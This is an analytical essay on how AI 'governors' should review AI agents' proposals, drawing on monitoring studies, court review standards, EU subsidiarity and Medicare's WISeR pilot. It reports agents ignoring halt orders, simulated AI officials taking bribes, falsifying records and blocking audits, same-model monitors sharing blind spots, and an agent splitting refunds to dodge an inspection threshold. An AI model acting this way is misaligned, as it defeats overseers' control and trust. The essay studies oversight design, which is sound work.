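Adding reviewers may not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how well a governor would check an agent built on the same model. Six fairly small models answered questions about medical images, then each judged its own answers in a fresh session. On average, they accepted 71% of the wrong answers. If an AI manager passed 71% of the false claims its agent had already passed, 28% of all false claims would get past both, compared with 16% if their errors were independent.

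The six models also judged wrong answers, both their own and one another's, without knowing who had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a reason to be cautious about calling this favouritism. They repeated four earlier experiments in which AI judges had seemed to prefer their own work, and also measured how often a judge voted for another model's wrong answer to the same question. Most of the apparent favouritism also appeared when the wrong answer was another model's, so it came mainly from judges being unsure about questions they had themselves got wrong. After accounting for this, only about half of the earlier findings remained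 statistically significant.

For an owner, the result is much the same either way, because a governor confused by the same cases as its agent will approve the agent's proposals in those cases. But the cause matters when choosing a remedy. Hiding who wrote a proposal would help if the governor were recognising its own kind, but in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges of medical answers, hiding the author's identity removed only about 8% of the bias.

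The obvious alternative is to use a different model as governor. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested a second model as a reviewer on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors in total. Two separate reviews by Claude caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come more from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer than from its being a different model. A cheaper model from Google did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

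A foreign reviewer also makes errors of its own. By a rough keyword count, about 7% of the false alarms in Song's experiment came from reviewers that said a real feature or tool didn't exist because they didn't know about it. A governor that made this error would veto good proposals because they were unfamiliar.

A governor that runs on the same model as the agent can still be useful if it looks at something the agent didn't. *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes the success of same-model checking to narrower questions and fresh evidence, such as looking up a disputed fact, and warns that shared blind spots survive when nobody examines the claim. Jin and colleagues got a similar result. When a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. Having it check one specific visible detail worked better, catching about 24%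 of the wrong answers it had accepted but also overturning 12% of the correct ones.

Anthropic's experience with Claudius's procedures supports the same conclusion. When an agent is considering a refund, asking the manager to fetch the courier's tracking record will probably help more than asking what it thinks of a claim the agent already believes.

Evidence from AI agents that check their own work gives some support to the case for a governor that refuses. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten such agents on computing tasks. About 93% of the errors they reported were real, but they missed many others. If governors behave similarly, an owner should take their refusals seriously and trust their approvals much less.

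### Whether the refused agent stops

A veto has no effect if the agent goes ahead anyway. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave AI agents a harmless task on a server that displayed a notice forbidding automated access. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each withdrew in all 20 trials, GPT-4o in 75% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 55%. Llama 3.3 70B mostly failed to register the notice. In a smaller test, GPT-4o usually carried on if its instructions said the owner had authorised the work.

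Stopping an agent in the middle of a task was harder. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini kept working after an order to halt in all 40 trials, including 20 in which they acknowledged the order, while Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed 80% of the time. On a separate mock task, six models stopped in 23% of trials when the order relied on their cooperation, and in all 120 trials when the surrounding software cut them off.

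These models are no longer the newest, and a notice on a server differs somewhat from a superior's refusal. Even so, an owner would be unwise to rely on an agent's obedience when it is so simple to withhold the authority to act. In the refund case, the agent has no authority to pay, so the £40 stays in the account however the agent responds to the manager's answer.

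## The case for a veto limited to stated grounds

An AI manager that controls the money can stop any refund. On the third view, the owner should decide beforehand which refunds it may stop. The owner might list three grounds: the courier's record shows delivery, the shop has already refunded the order, or the amount is more than the customer paid. If one of them applies, the manager rejects the request and names the ground. If none applies, the manager may tell the agent that the refund looks unwise, ask for more evidence or pass the request to a person, but may not reject it. The owner also has to limit how often the manager can ask for evidence, because otherwise it could block any refund by continuing to ask.

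The refund agent can then tell which requests will fail without guessing at its manager's preferences. The owner can also check refusals more easily, since it is simpler to find out whether the courier recorded a delivery than whether a refund was a good idea. The owner settles the matter once for a whole class of claims, so the manager doesn't have to compare each claim with the threshold *G*/(*G* + *L*). However, the manager must let through some proposals that it correctly judges to be bad.

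### How judges limit themselves

Appeal judges face a similar problem, because they review decisions that somebody else has made with some care. A guide by the Ninth Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court for the western United States, sets out several standards for this review. Judges review questions of law, such as what a contract means, *de novo*, which means they consider the matter as if nobody had decided it yet. They reverse a finding of fact only for clear error, which requires a "definite and firm conviction" that the trial judge made a mistake. If the evidence allows two views, the trial judge's choice stands, even if the appeal judges would have chosen the other.

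Courts usually apply a third kind of review to decisions by government agencies. A court may strike down a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency relied on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to count as expert judgement. The court may not replace the agency's view of the best policy with its own.

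The choice of standard depends largely on who is better placed to decide. A trial judge who watched a witness testify can assess the witness's honesty better than appeal judges reading a transcript. The appeal court is better placed when the answer will serve as a rule in later cases. Some questions mix fact and law, and in a 2021 copyright case between Google and Oracle, the Supreme Court told reviewing courts to separate the factual and legal parts and apply the proper standard to each.

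An AI manager could treat a refund request the same way. It should decide for itself whether the returns policy covers a parcel left with a neighbour, because the answer will affect many later claims. Whether this parcel arrived is a question of fact, so the manager could accept the agent's finding unless it is clearly wrong. Offering an upset customer a £5 voucher as well is a matter of discretion, so the manager could let the offer stand unless no sensible agent would have made it.

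The comparison is weakest on questions of fact. An AI manager can usually read everything the agent read, so the agent is no better placed to judge the facts. But according to the same guide, appeal judges defer to findings of fact even when the trial judge worked only from documents, presumably because they see little gain in deciding every case twice. A second reading takes an AI governor very little effort, so deference is justified only if that reading would introduce more mistakes than it removes, which an experiment can test.

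An owner could also adopt a rule that courts use. As the Ninth Circuit explains, judges assess an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave for it. A language model asked to defend last week's refusal can easily produce a new, plausible reason, so an owner who audits refusals should consider only the ground the governor recorded at the time.

### Subsidiarity

Some grounds concern who should decide. Kammer (2013), in *Catholic Social Thought (CST) and Subsidiarity*, quotes Pope Pius XI, who in 1931 called it an injustice to give a higher association what "lesser and subordinate organizations can do". This principle, called subsidiarity, is now part of European Union law. Except in fields reserved to it, the Union may act only if its member states can't sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects.

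A governor that followed this principle would let a building's residents decide whether to allow late music, as long as nobody outside could hear it. It could step in when ten agents draw on one promotional budget, because none of them can see how much they are spending in total.

The European Union also has a working system of review on a single ground, although its lower bodies review the higher one. Its *Protocol on the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2016) gives national parliaments eight weeks to object to a draft law and requires them to explain why it breaches subsidiarity. Each country has two votes. If objections reach a third of all votes (a quarter for some police and justice matters), whoever wrote the draft must review it, then keep, amend or withdraw it, giving reasons. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, if objections reach a majority,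 the Union's legislators must also consider whether the draft breaches subsidiarity, and can reject it.

The parliaments have seldom got that far. The European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) counts three cases since 2009 in which objections reached the lower threshold, and none in which they reached a majority. The European Commission, which drafts most Union laws, withdrew the first proposal, on the right to strike, but insisted that it had respected subsidiarity. The second, for a European public prosecutor, went ahead among only 20 member states. Objections to the third had no effect. The European Parliament also sees little evidence that the Commission changes its proposals much in response to objections.

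The ground for objecting may be useful even if the parliaments rarely invoke it, because the Commission may draft proposals with it in mind, just as an agent that knows its manager's limits asks for less. But the Commission can overrule the parliaments, so the small number of objections may be due as much to their weak power as to the narrow ground.

### Inspection and complaint

A reviewer also has to decide when to look. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the American Congress can watch the agencies it creates. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for trouble themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the information and legal standing to challenge an agency, and then wait for complaints.

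In *Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins explains that legislators prefer to wait for complaints because other people do the searching, a complaint shows that the trouble matters to voters, and the legislator can take credit for fixing it. Most of these reasons don't apply to an AI governor, which has no voters to please and can read every request with little effort. But a complaint would still give it information. The family across the street, for example, knows how loud the music is. A governor could post each proposed change to the house rules for a week and look closely only at those that draw an objection. American agencies do something similar under a 1946 law that requires them to announce what they are considering, take comments and connect their decision to the evidence.

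Complaints come from people who know they have lost something and have the means to object. McCubbins accepts that elaborate procedures favour well-organised and well-financed groups, and that legislators lose little by overlooking groups whose members are scattered. In the shop, a customer who is wrongly refused a refund may complain, but nobody complains about getting one they weren't owed. The manager therefore has to inspect every claim for signs of fraud. It can wait for complaints when the victims will notice the harm and somebody can still undo it.

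The governed may also learn to use the procedure to their own advantage. Magazinnik's university lecture slides, *The Bureaucracy*, contrast McCubbins and Schwartz's account with that of the political scientist Rachel Potter, who argues that agencies respond to the rules Congress sets and bend them in their own favor. For example, an agent that learned its manager inspects only refunds above £100 could split a £360 refund into four of £90. McCubbins was later more guarded. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) worked out conditions under which delegation with oversight works well, and others under which it amounts to giving the power away.

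### Ali's experiment

An owner can borrow the wording of a limit from human institutions, but can't learn from them whether an AI reviewer needs one. Ali studied that question in *Who May Overrule the Agent?* by giving language models a proposal to review and comparing what happened when their recommendations always took effect with what happened when only some did.

The first set of 96 tasks concerned policy. Each task had seven imaginary people, seven possible policies, and a measure of how far each policy was from what each person wanted. One person had a guarantee that the chosen policy would be within a certain distance of what they wanted. Among the policies that honoured this guarantee, the best was the one with the smallest total distance, with some people counting for more than others. In the second set, also of 96 tasks, the options were portfolios of public projects. A portfolio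 had to stay within a budget and reach a minimum coverage of a protected group, and the best was the one with the greatest public benefit among those that met both requirements.

A proposal was correct (*C*) if it was the best option that met the requirements, violating (*V*) if it broke a requirement, and compliant but suboptimal (*U*) otherwise.

Ali planted one proposal of each kind in every task, which gave 288 reviews per model in each set. The reviewers were Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, two openly available models small enough to run on a desktop or laptop. For each review, the model filled in a record with the relevant figures, said whether the proposal broke a requirement, and recommended an option.

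Under broad override, the software followed any recommendation it could read, including one to keep the proposal. Under the evidence gate, it first checked the reviewer's record against the task's data. It replaced the proposal with the recommended option only if the record correctly showed that the proposal broke a requirement and that the replacement didn't. Otherwise it kept the original. Ali applied both rules to the same review, so any difference in outcome came from the rule and not from variation in the model's behaviour between runs.

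The table gives the share of cases that ended with the best option under the gate, minus the share under broad override, in percentage points. A positive figure means the gate did better.

| Tasks and reviewer | Correct | Violating | Compliant but suboptimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policy, Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolios, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
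| Portfolios, Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

On the policy tasks, each model with broad override changed 85 of the 96 correct proposals to something worse. Under the gate, all 96 survived. This was guaranteed, because an accurate record cannot show a violation in a correct proposal. The experiment therefore measured how much damage the gate could prevent.

Across all of Mistral's policy reviews, only about three final choices broke the guarantee, so at least 82 of the 85 replacements were lawful but inferior. When Ali had the models make their own proposals on the same tasks, both usually picked the option kindest to the protected person instead of the best one overall. A reviewer with that habit would change a good policy to be kinder to that person, which probably explains much of the damage.

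An earlier, simpler test by Ali supports this reading. When only one option met the requirement, broad override led to the right result about 94% of the time with Qwen and 96% with Mistral, against 97% and 99% under the gate. The models could enforce a requirement well enough. They had trouble when several options met it and they had to choose among them, a choice that a veto on stated grounds takes away.

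The last column shows the gate's drawback. On the portfolios, Mistral under broad override changed 84 of the 96 compliant but suboptimal proposals to the best available option, and Qwen changed 49. The gate blocked all of these improvements because there was no violation to prove.

### Which rule wins

Ali combines the three columns in one formula. Let π_s be the share of proposals that arrive in state *s*, and let δ_s be the gate's advantage in that state. The gate's overall advantage is

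Δ = Σ π_s δ_s = π_C δ_C + π_V δ_V + π_U δ_U.

If Mistral reviews the portfolios and 80% of proposals are correct, 10% violate a requirement and 10% are compliant but suboptimal, then Δ = 0.8 × 40.6 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.1 × 87.5, or about +23.7 points, so the owner should use the gate. If the reviewer is the same but only 30% of proposals are correct, 10% violate a requirement and 60% are compliant but suboptimal, then Δ = 12.2 − 52.5, or about −40.3 points, so the owner should let the reviewer overrule freely.

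If no proposals violate a requirement, the gate does better on portfolios once the share of correct proposals exceeds 68.3% with Mistral or 46.2% with Qwen. On the policy tasks, the thresholds are only 6.6% and 2.3%, because the reviewers were so poor at finding improvements there.

Most of the models' own policy proposals were compliant but suboptimal, and the gate can't help with those. Out of 96 proposals each, Qwen produced 8 correct, 14 violating and 74 compliant but suboptimal, and Mistral produced 4, 3 and 89. Broad override by Qwen fixed two imperfect choices and spoiled seven of the eight correct ones. Broad override by Mistral fixed six and spoiled all four. Under the gate, Qwen's review fixed one and spoiled none, while Mistral's fixed none and spoiled none. The gate's main merit here was that it did no harm, and an owner might fairly question whether the review was useful.

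Δ counts only whether the final choice is the best one, so an unlawful portfolio and a slightly suboptimal one count as equal failures. When the three kinds of proposal were equally common, the gate did better on compliance alone in all four comparisons, by 28.5 points for Qwen on portfolios and by 1 to 8 points in the other three. If a violation is much worse than a missed improvement, an owner could sensibly choose the gate even when Δ is negative.

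The formula also shows that the argument depends on the reviewer being fallible. A perfect reviewer would never spoil a correct proposal, so δ_C would be zero, and it would improve every suboptimal one, so δ_U would be −100. Broad override would then never lose. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably make few mistakes with tables of seven options, and results from two small models are weak evidence about them. But most of a real governor's discretionary decisions, such as whether a voucher is generous enough, have no such table. An owner who can't tell which proposals were correct can't estimate δ_C or δ_U, and so can't know whether the reviewer has become good enough to overrule freely.

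### When the reviewer may leave a proposal alone

Reviewers in the main experiment always had to recommend something, which may have led them to change proposals that were fine. Ali therefore ran a follow-up on 48 of the policy tasks, again with all three kinds of proposal. This time the reviewer had to choose explicitly whether to retain the proposal, replace it or escalate, and it was to escalate when it couldn't verify the comparison.

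Qwen became passive, retaining all 48 correct proposals, all 48 suboptimal ones, and 19 of the 48 that broke the guarantee. Mistral, by contrast, replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones, three of which broke the guarantee. It also repaired 47 of the 48 violations. Of the 48 suboptimal proposals, it found the best option for 30 and turned five others into violations. Neither model escalated any cases.

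Adding the gate made no difference to Qwen's results, since Qwen rarely overreached. For Mistral, it preserved all 48 correct proposals and prevented the five new violations, but it also blocked the 30 improvements. The gate can restrain a reviewer that intervenes too often, but it can't catch violations the reviewer misses, so Qwen's 19 missed violations would have gone through under either rule. If a governor approves nearly everything under a strict list of grounds, its owner should check whether it is missing violations before concluding that there were none.

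Neither model escalated, which is also a problem for supporters of a limited veto, because escalation is meant to catch what the stated grounds don't cover. Both models had the option and made many errors, but neither showed any sign of detecting when a decision was beyond its ability.

### Harm that nobody listed

Suppose a refund agent proposes to pay a customer £40 and send her a neighbour's phone number so she can ask whether the courier left the parcel next door. The courier has no record of delivery, the shop hasn't refunded the order before and the amount is right. The manager can see that the shop shouldn't hand out the neighbour's number, but none of its three grounds for a veto covers that. Ali warns that a gate built on an incomplete requirement can "preserve the wrong objective very reliably".

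The European system has drawn the same complaint. *Making sense of subsidiarity and the early warning mechanism* (2014), an analysis from the Swedish research institute SIEPS, says that national parliaments that keep to their one ground have to argue about a fairly technical legal question, which largely keeps them from asking whether the Union should be giving the proposal priority. Heleno Terrinha, in *The legisprudential role of national parliaments in the European Union*, would also let them object that the Union lacks the power to act or that a measure goes further than it needs to. Goldoni, in *The Early Warning System and the Monti II Regulation* (2014), would keep the one ground but interpret it politically.

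When a harmful proposal falls outside the stated grounds for a veto, adding a new ground seems better for an AI governor than reading an old one more broadly. Once the owner has added "discloses another person's details", everyone can see the new ground and the next agent won't make the same proposal. Reading an old ground more broadly stops the harm sooner, but nobody can then predict what else the governor will veto under it. Still, if grounds are added only after a problem appears, the list always misses the first case of each kind, and some first cases do serious harm.

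The owner could cover these with a general ground for serious and irreversible harm, and allow the governor only to hold such a proposal until a person has looked at it. A wrongful hold would then delay the proposal, not end it. The governor would still have to recognise the harm and act on it, and Ali's two reviewers give little reason to assume that it would.

### Vague grounds and missing checks

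A ground such as "the refund is unreasonable" gives the governor nearly as much freedom as a broad override, which the list of grounds was supposed to prevent. Judges can apply "arbitrary and capricious", which sounds no more precise, because decades of decisions have tied it to particular failings, such as ignoring an important part of the problem. A new governor has no such history, but the owner can supply some by attaching examples of past requests that do and don't count as unreasonable. The owner can also check whether the governor cites that ground far more often than the specific ones. Legislators, too, stretch a ground when it is the only one they have. National parliaments in the European system can object only on grounds of subsidiarity, but their objections have ranged well beyond it.

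Some other grounds are clear but hard to check. "The contract must be lawful" is a clear ground, but it wouldn't have stopped Seymour Cash from approving the onion contract, because Seymour didn't know about the Onion Futures Act. Ali's software could test every claim of a violation because it held the correct figures for all seven options. Without such figures, the gate has to rely on what the reviewer claims.

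The owner can still demand evidence that software or a person can verify. For example, the owner could require a governor that rejects a contract as unlawful to name the statute and quote the clause. That would expose invented violations, but not the ones the governor missed. The owner could also separate the finding from the power to act on it. McCubbins describes an American example in which one body originally had to identify a workplace hazard before a different agency could regulate it. A second AI system could make the finding, but if it runs on the same model as the governor, it may well miss the same hazards.

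Having reviewers record more information is not a substitute for a check. In one variation, Ali had the reviewers also record the total distance for the option they recommended. Qwen then found the best policy less often and Mistral more often. But Mistral's compliance on violating proposals fell from 100% to about 85%, and the software couldn't read 38 of its 288 records. When a record was unreadable, the original proposal stayed in force by default, which may explain part of the fall. An owner who cares more about violations than about delay should have the system hold a proposal when the review fails.

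### Amendment, and how it becomes rewriting

When a proposal has a listed fault, correcting it is often quicker than rejecting it. If an agent asks to refund £46 on a £40 order, the manager can cut the refund to £40 and the customer gets paid today. The reviewer in Ali's evidence gate also replaces a violating proposal rather than just blocking it, so the experiment doesn't show how often a governor with only a veto would wrongly stop a good proposal.

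Amendment is safest when the fault has only one remedy. The employee's request to work every day in May was clearly illegal, since the law forbids working seven days in a row, but it could be fixed in many ways. Luna could have struck out every Sunday or every Wednesday, and only the employee knew which days off would hurt least. In Ali's results, the reviewers nearly always found the compliant option when there was only one. In the follow-up, which had several, Mistral repaired 47 of 48 violations but chose the best repair only nine times. So it makes sense for a governor to amend a proposal when there is one way to fix it and to return it when there are several.

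The larger danger is that a reviewer could use a small fault to change the whole proposal. Under Ali's gate, a reviewer that has proved a violation may substitute any compliant option, however little it resembles the original. A manager that dislikes cash refunds could cite the extra £6 and replace the refund with £40 of store credit. It would also have a reason to search for small faults in proposals it dislikes. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this power discourages subordinates, and a list of grounds doesn't remove it if any ground lets the reviewer rewrite the whole proposal.

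Human institutions often avoid the problem by separating the power to reject a proposal from the power to rewrite it. A court that strikes down a regulation generally can't write a new one, and under the European Union's protocol, only a draft's author decides whether to amend it after national parliaments object. An owner who wants a faster process can let the governor amend a proposal, but only the part that the cited ground covers. Software can compare the two versions and block an amendment that changes anything else. The proposer should also be free to withdraw the amended version and try again.

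None of this recovers the improvements that the gate blocks. Ali suggests, without testing it, that a reviewer could repair verifiable violations on its own and send mere improvements to a vote, a person or a more expensive process. It would be cheaper to return the improvement to the proposer as advice. On the portfolios, an agent that took Mistral's advice on its suboptimal proposals would have gained a lot. But the agent would also receive advice on its correct proposals, much of it bad, and would have to tell the good advice from the bad. If it accepted every suggestion, the result would be the same as under broad override.

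## The case for leaving the last word to people or to the governed

On the fourth view, an AI governor may delay a proposal but never block it permanently, however sound its judgement. Someone else must be able to approve the proposal over the governor's objection. A shop's owner could do this for a refund, since it is the owner's money, and the residents of a block of flats could do it for the house rules they live under. Restricting vetoes to a list of stated grounds doesn't meet this demand, because a governor could follow the list perfectly and still hold a final veto.

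### Why good judgement may not be enough

The simplest argument is that every governor makes mistakes, and the residents need a way to correct them. A governor with a final veto over the house rules could veto the residents' proposal to replace it. This argument weakens as the governor improves.

The argument from accountability applies even to an AI governor that rarely makes mistakes. The governor has no money to pay damages and no job to lose, so its human owner has to answer for what it does. It would be unfair to blame the owner for a refusal they could not reverse.

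Concentrated power becomes a worry when many AI governors run on the same model. If thousands of shops and landlords use it, one quirk in the model blocks the same kind of proposal everywhere, and whoever can alter the model can alter all those decisions. Letting people in each place override their governor limits the damage, even if each governor judges better than the person it replaced.

Legitimacy is the most disputed issue. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) draws on two philosophers who would disagree about whether an AI governor's final veto could be legitimate. Joseph Raz ties legitimate authority to how well it helps the governed act on reasons they already have, so a governor that reliably did this for the residents might earn a final veto. Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree whenever somebody has arbitrary power over them, even if that power is never used against them. On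 his account, better judgement doesn't help, because the residents would still depend on the governor's goodwill. But his objection is strongest against a governor that can refuse for any reason. A veto limited to three published grounds is much less arbitrary, provided the residents control the list.

### Simulated governments

Much of the evidence on how AI agents use public power comes from simulations. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) had 21 to 28 agents run a government, each playing an institution such as a treasury or a parliament. They compared three structures, which they labelled communist (authority concentrated in a small executive and a planning agency), socialist (an elected parliament and a constitutional court) and federal (an American-style separation of branches). They warn that these structures don't represent real countries.

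An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, checked 28,112 transcript segments for abuses such as bribery, falsified records and blocked audits. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment crossed fixed thresholds for severity and confidence. The table gives the share of runs that failed.

| Model | Concentrated executive | Elected parliament and court | Separated branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
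| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two other Qwen models failed in at least 90% of runs under every structure. Qwen3.5-4B failed every time, so no structure could show a benefit. Vedanta and Kumaraguru call this saturation and claim structure matters more than the model only for models that fail less often.

For GPT-5 mini and Claude, structure seems to matter more than the choice of model. The gap between the best and worst structure was 58 points for GPT-5 mini and 70 for Claude, while the gap between the two models under the same structure ranged from 5 to 48 points. When the smallest Qwen model is included, the two effects are closer, averaging about 53 points for structure and 45 for the choice of model.

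Each figure comes from only 8 to 12 runs. Claude's difference between 10% and 80% (one run against eight) would rarely arise by chance, but its difference between 10% and 40% (one against four) easily could. It's also unclear what made the parliamentary structure safer. The American template had plenty of formal checks, yet Claude did worst under it. The templates differ in their institutions and economies, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of oversight.

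Human raters checked the AI judge on 200 segments. They agreed with 82% of its reports of corruption, and it caught 74% of the cases they found. Vedanta and Kumaraguru infer that their corruption rates are slightly too low. That may be true of segments, but a single false alarm fails a whole run. The 180 runs in the main results average about 156 segments, so a judge that wrongly failed 1% of clean segments would fail about 79% of clean runs. The actual false-alarm rate must have been far lower for Claude under the parliamentary structure, where nine runs in ten passed. Longer transcripts still had more chances to fail.

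Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) changed the institutions in *Democracy-in-Silico* one step at a time, which makes the cause easier to see. Seventeen agents, most of them playing citizens and politicians with traumatic pasts, went through ten legislative sessions that included a budget crisis and a water shortage. An index of power-grabbing language averaged 1.85 under weak rules and free debate. It fell to 0.92 when the agents' instructions included a charter on public welfare and minority participation, and to 0.45 when an AI mediator also suggested compromises. The number of policies passed rose from two to nine.

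The mediator had no veto, so the result is some evidence that an AI can improve decisions without having the last word. But the index comes from a rule-based scan of what the agents said, and a charter about public welfare may improve their language more than their conduct. Srinivasan and Patapati also ran each set-up only a few times.

Neither experiment let a person overrule the agents, so neither directly tests the fourth view. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a design that gives people a role. Agents with different owners write the working rules as smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain that run as written. Ordinary software carries out the work under those contracts. People judge what happens and bear the sanctions, because every agent traces back to a human owner. Only people can change the foundational rules or the thresholds at which the system freezes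 suspicious work.

If people don't respond to a warning, the software freezes the work. The freeze is formally a suspensive veto, but it becomes final if nobody reviews it. Ruan and Zhang also expect that if most owners are reasonable and each agent answers to its owner, the agents together will serve society. That doesn't follow when the owners' interests conflict. For example, ten agents that each faithfully serve a different farmer could still drain a shared well.

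### How an override could work

A much smaller procedure would be enough for the block of flats. Suppose it has 40 flats with one vote each, and 24 vote to allow music until midnight. The governor has seven days to respond. If it stays silent, the rule takes effect, since the residents can repeal it later. A proposal to fell the trees would go to a person instead, because nobody could undo it.

On the seventh day, the governor vetoes the music rule, citing the family across the street. The veto lasts two weeks, during which the residents can drop the idea, settle for eleven o'clock, or pass the original rule again with two thirds of the flats, which is 27 votes. The 24 supporters so far would need to win over three neighbours. If they do, the rule takes effect and the governor can't veto it again.

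The family across the street has no vote, so an override can't be final. They have two weeks to appeal to somebody outside the building, such as a council officer, who has two more weeks to decide. If the officer misses the deadline, the old hours return until there is a decision. The whole process takes at most seven weeks if everyone meets the deadlines.

The size of the majority needed to override a veto determines how strong the veto is. If 21 votes were enough, the original 24 could vote again, and the veto would amount to a short delay and some advice. If an override needed all 40 votes, any one resident could make the veto final.

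A governor should also refuse more readily when others can reverse its decision. For the earlier £360 refund, where *G* was £40, the manager's threshold was a 10% chance of a false claim. Now suppose that customers can appeal to the owner. Let *s* be the chance that an honest customer appeals and wins, *r* the chance that a dishonest one does, and *D* the cost of the delay. A wrongful veto now costs, on average,

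*C* = *sD* + (1 − *s*)*G*,

and stopping a false claim saves (1 − *r*)*L*, so the manager should refuse when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + (1 − *r*)*L*).

If *D* is £2, *s* is 90% and *r* is 5%, then *C* is £5.80 and the threshold falls from 10% to about 1.7%. But if only 10% of honest customers appeal and win, *C* is £36.20 and the threshold is about 9.6%, so a veto that few people appeal is almost as dangerous as a final one.

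### Medicare's automated reviews

An American health programme shows how such a right can go unused. Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people over 65, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. On 1 January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR, which requires advance approval in six states for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for the spine. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that private technology companies handle the reviews, and that CMS, which runs Medicare, invited them to use AI.

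PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that the AI can't formally deny a request unless a licensed clinician signs off. In Texas, about 62% of requests gain approval on first submission, and 84% do after physicians review them. Physicians therefore seem to have cleared 22 of every 38 requests that didn't pass at first, which suggests their review is more than a formality. Some of those requests, though, may have passed because doctors supplied missing paperwork.

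The clinician's signature doesn't give a public body the last word, because the clinician works for the contractor. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May that the document launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. Under CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, a company may also be paid for a refusal unless a resubmission or an appeal overturns it. CMS ties payment to quality scores too, but EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for the pilot's records, found that low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%.

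The company therefore loses its fee for a wrongful refusal only if somebody contests it successfully. Doctors can resubmit a request, but an appeal is harder. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim. A clinic that can't risk treating the patient for nothing can't appeal, so *s* in the formula is low for those clinics.

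The published figures don't show how many refusals were wrong. EFF counts more than 20,000 refusals by two companies in the first three months, and Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, reports that a lawsuit revealed 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. No public tally of WISeR appeals and their outcomes seems to exist, and Olsen (2026), in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, reports that lawmakers were still asking for more data in June.

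Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, overturned nearly all the appealed refusals of admission to skilled nursing facilities, according to a 2026 report by the health department's inspector general cited in the health magazine POZ. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong is probably lower.

WISeR also shows why a time limit needs a default outcome. If a missed deadline has no automatic result, a reviewer can block a request by doing nothing. RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays* reports limits of one day for urgent requests and three for routine ones. In February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. The contractor took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. In Washington state,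 hospitals said that procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Hanson notes that CMS's letters to the contractors don't establish that patients lost care they needed.

### Human review at machine speed

Critics of this view can reply that human review may also become rubber-stamping. An AI can produce plausible refusals faster than anyone can read them. A clinician who gets hundreds a day may sign nearly all of them, which gives the AI's decisions unearned authority and leaves the clinician to take the blame.

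Reviewing the two companies' 20,000 refusals at ten minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or about seven clinicians working full-time for three months. At one minute each, a single clinician could sign them all in less than three months. Careful review looks affordable, but the company that would pay for it earns more when refusals stand. Having someone with no stake in the result employ the reviewers would solve part of this problem.

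Money isn't the only reason cities come to rely on automated systems. In *What If AI Systems Self-Operate Our Cities?*, Jieutsa (2026) interviewed eleven Quebec city managers about imagined scenarios and describes a drift toward "self-operating governance", in which officials supervise automated systems instead of running services themselves. In a companion paper, *The status quo*, Jieutsa attributes Quebec cities' growing reliance on technology to a mix of structural factors, including the perceived benefits of AI, and not to any declared ideology. The interviews suggest that a city could reach this arrangement without ever voting for it, though interviews about scenarios can't show how often these managers would catch a bad decision.

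Even without formal power, an AI may gradually erode an official's judgement on important decisions. *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l’IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026) describes an investigation by the journalist Steven Hsieh, who sees this risk in 1,974 ChatGPT sessions he obtained from the city manager of Kingsland, a town of about 20,000 people in Georgia. Only this manager handed over a full history, so the case is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

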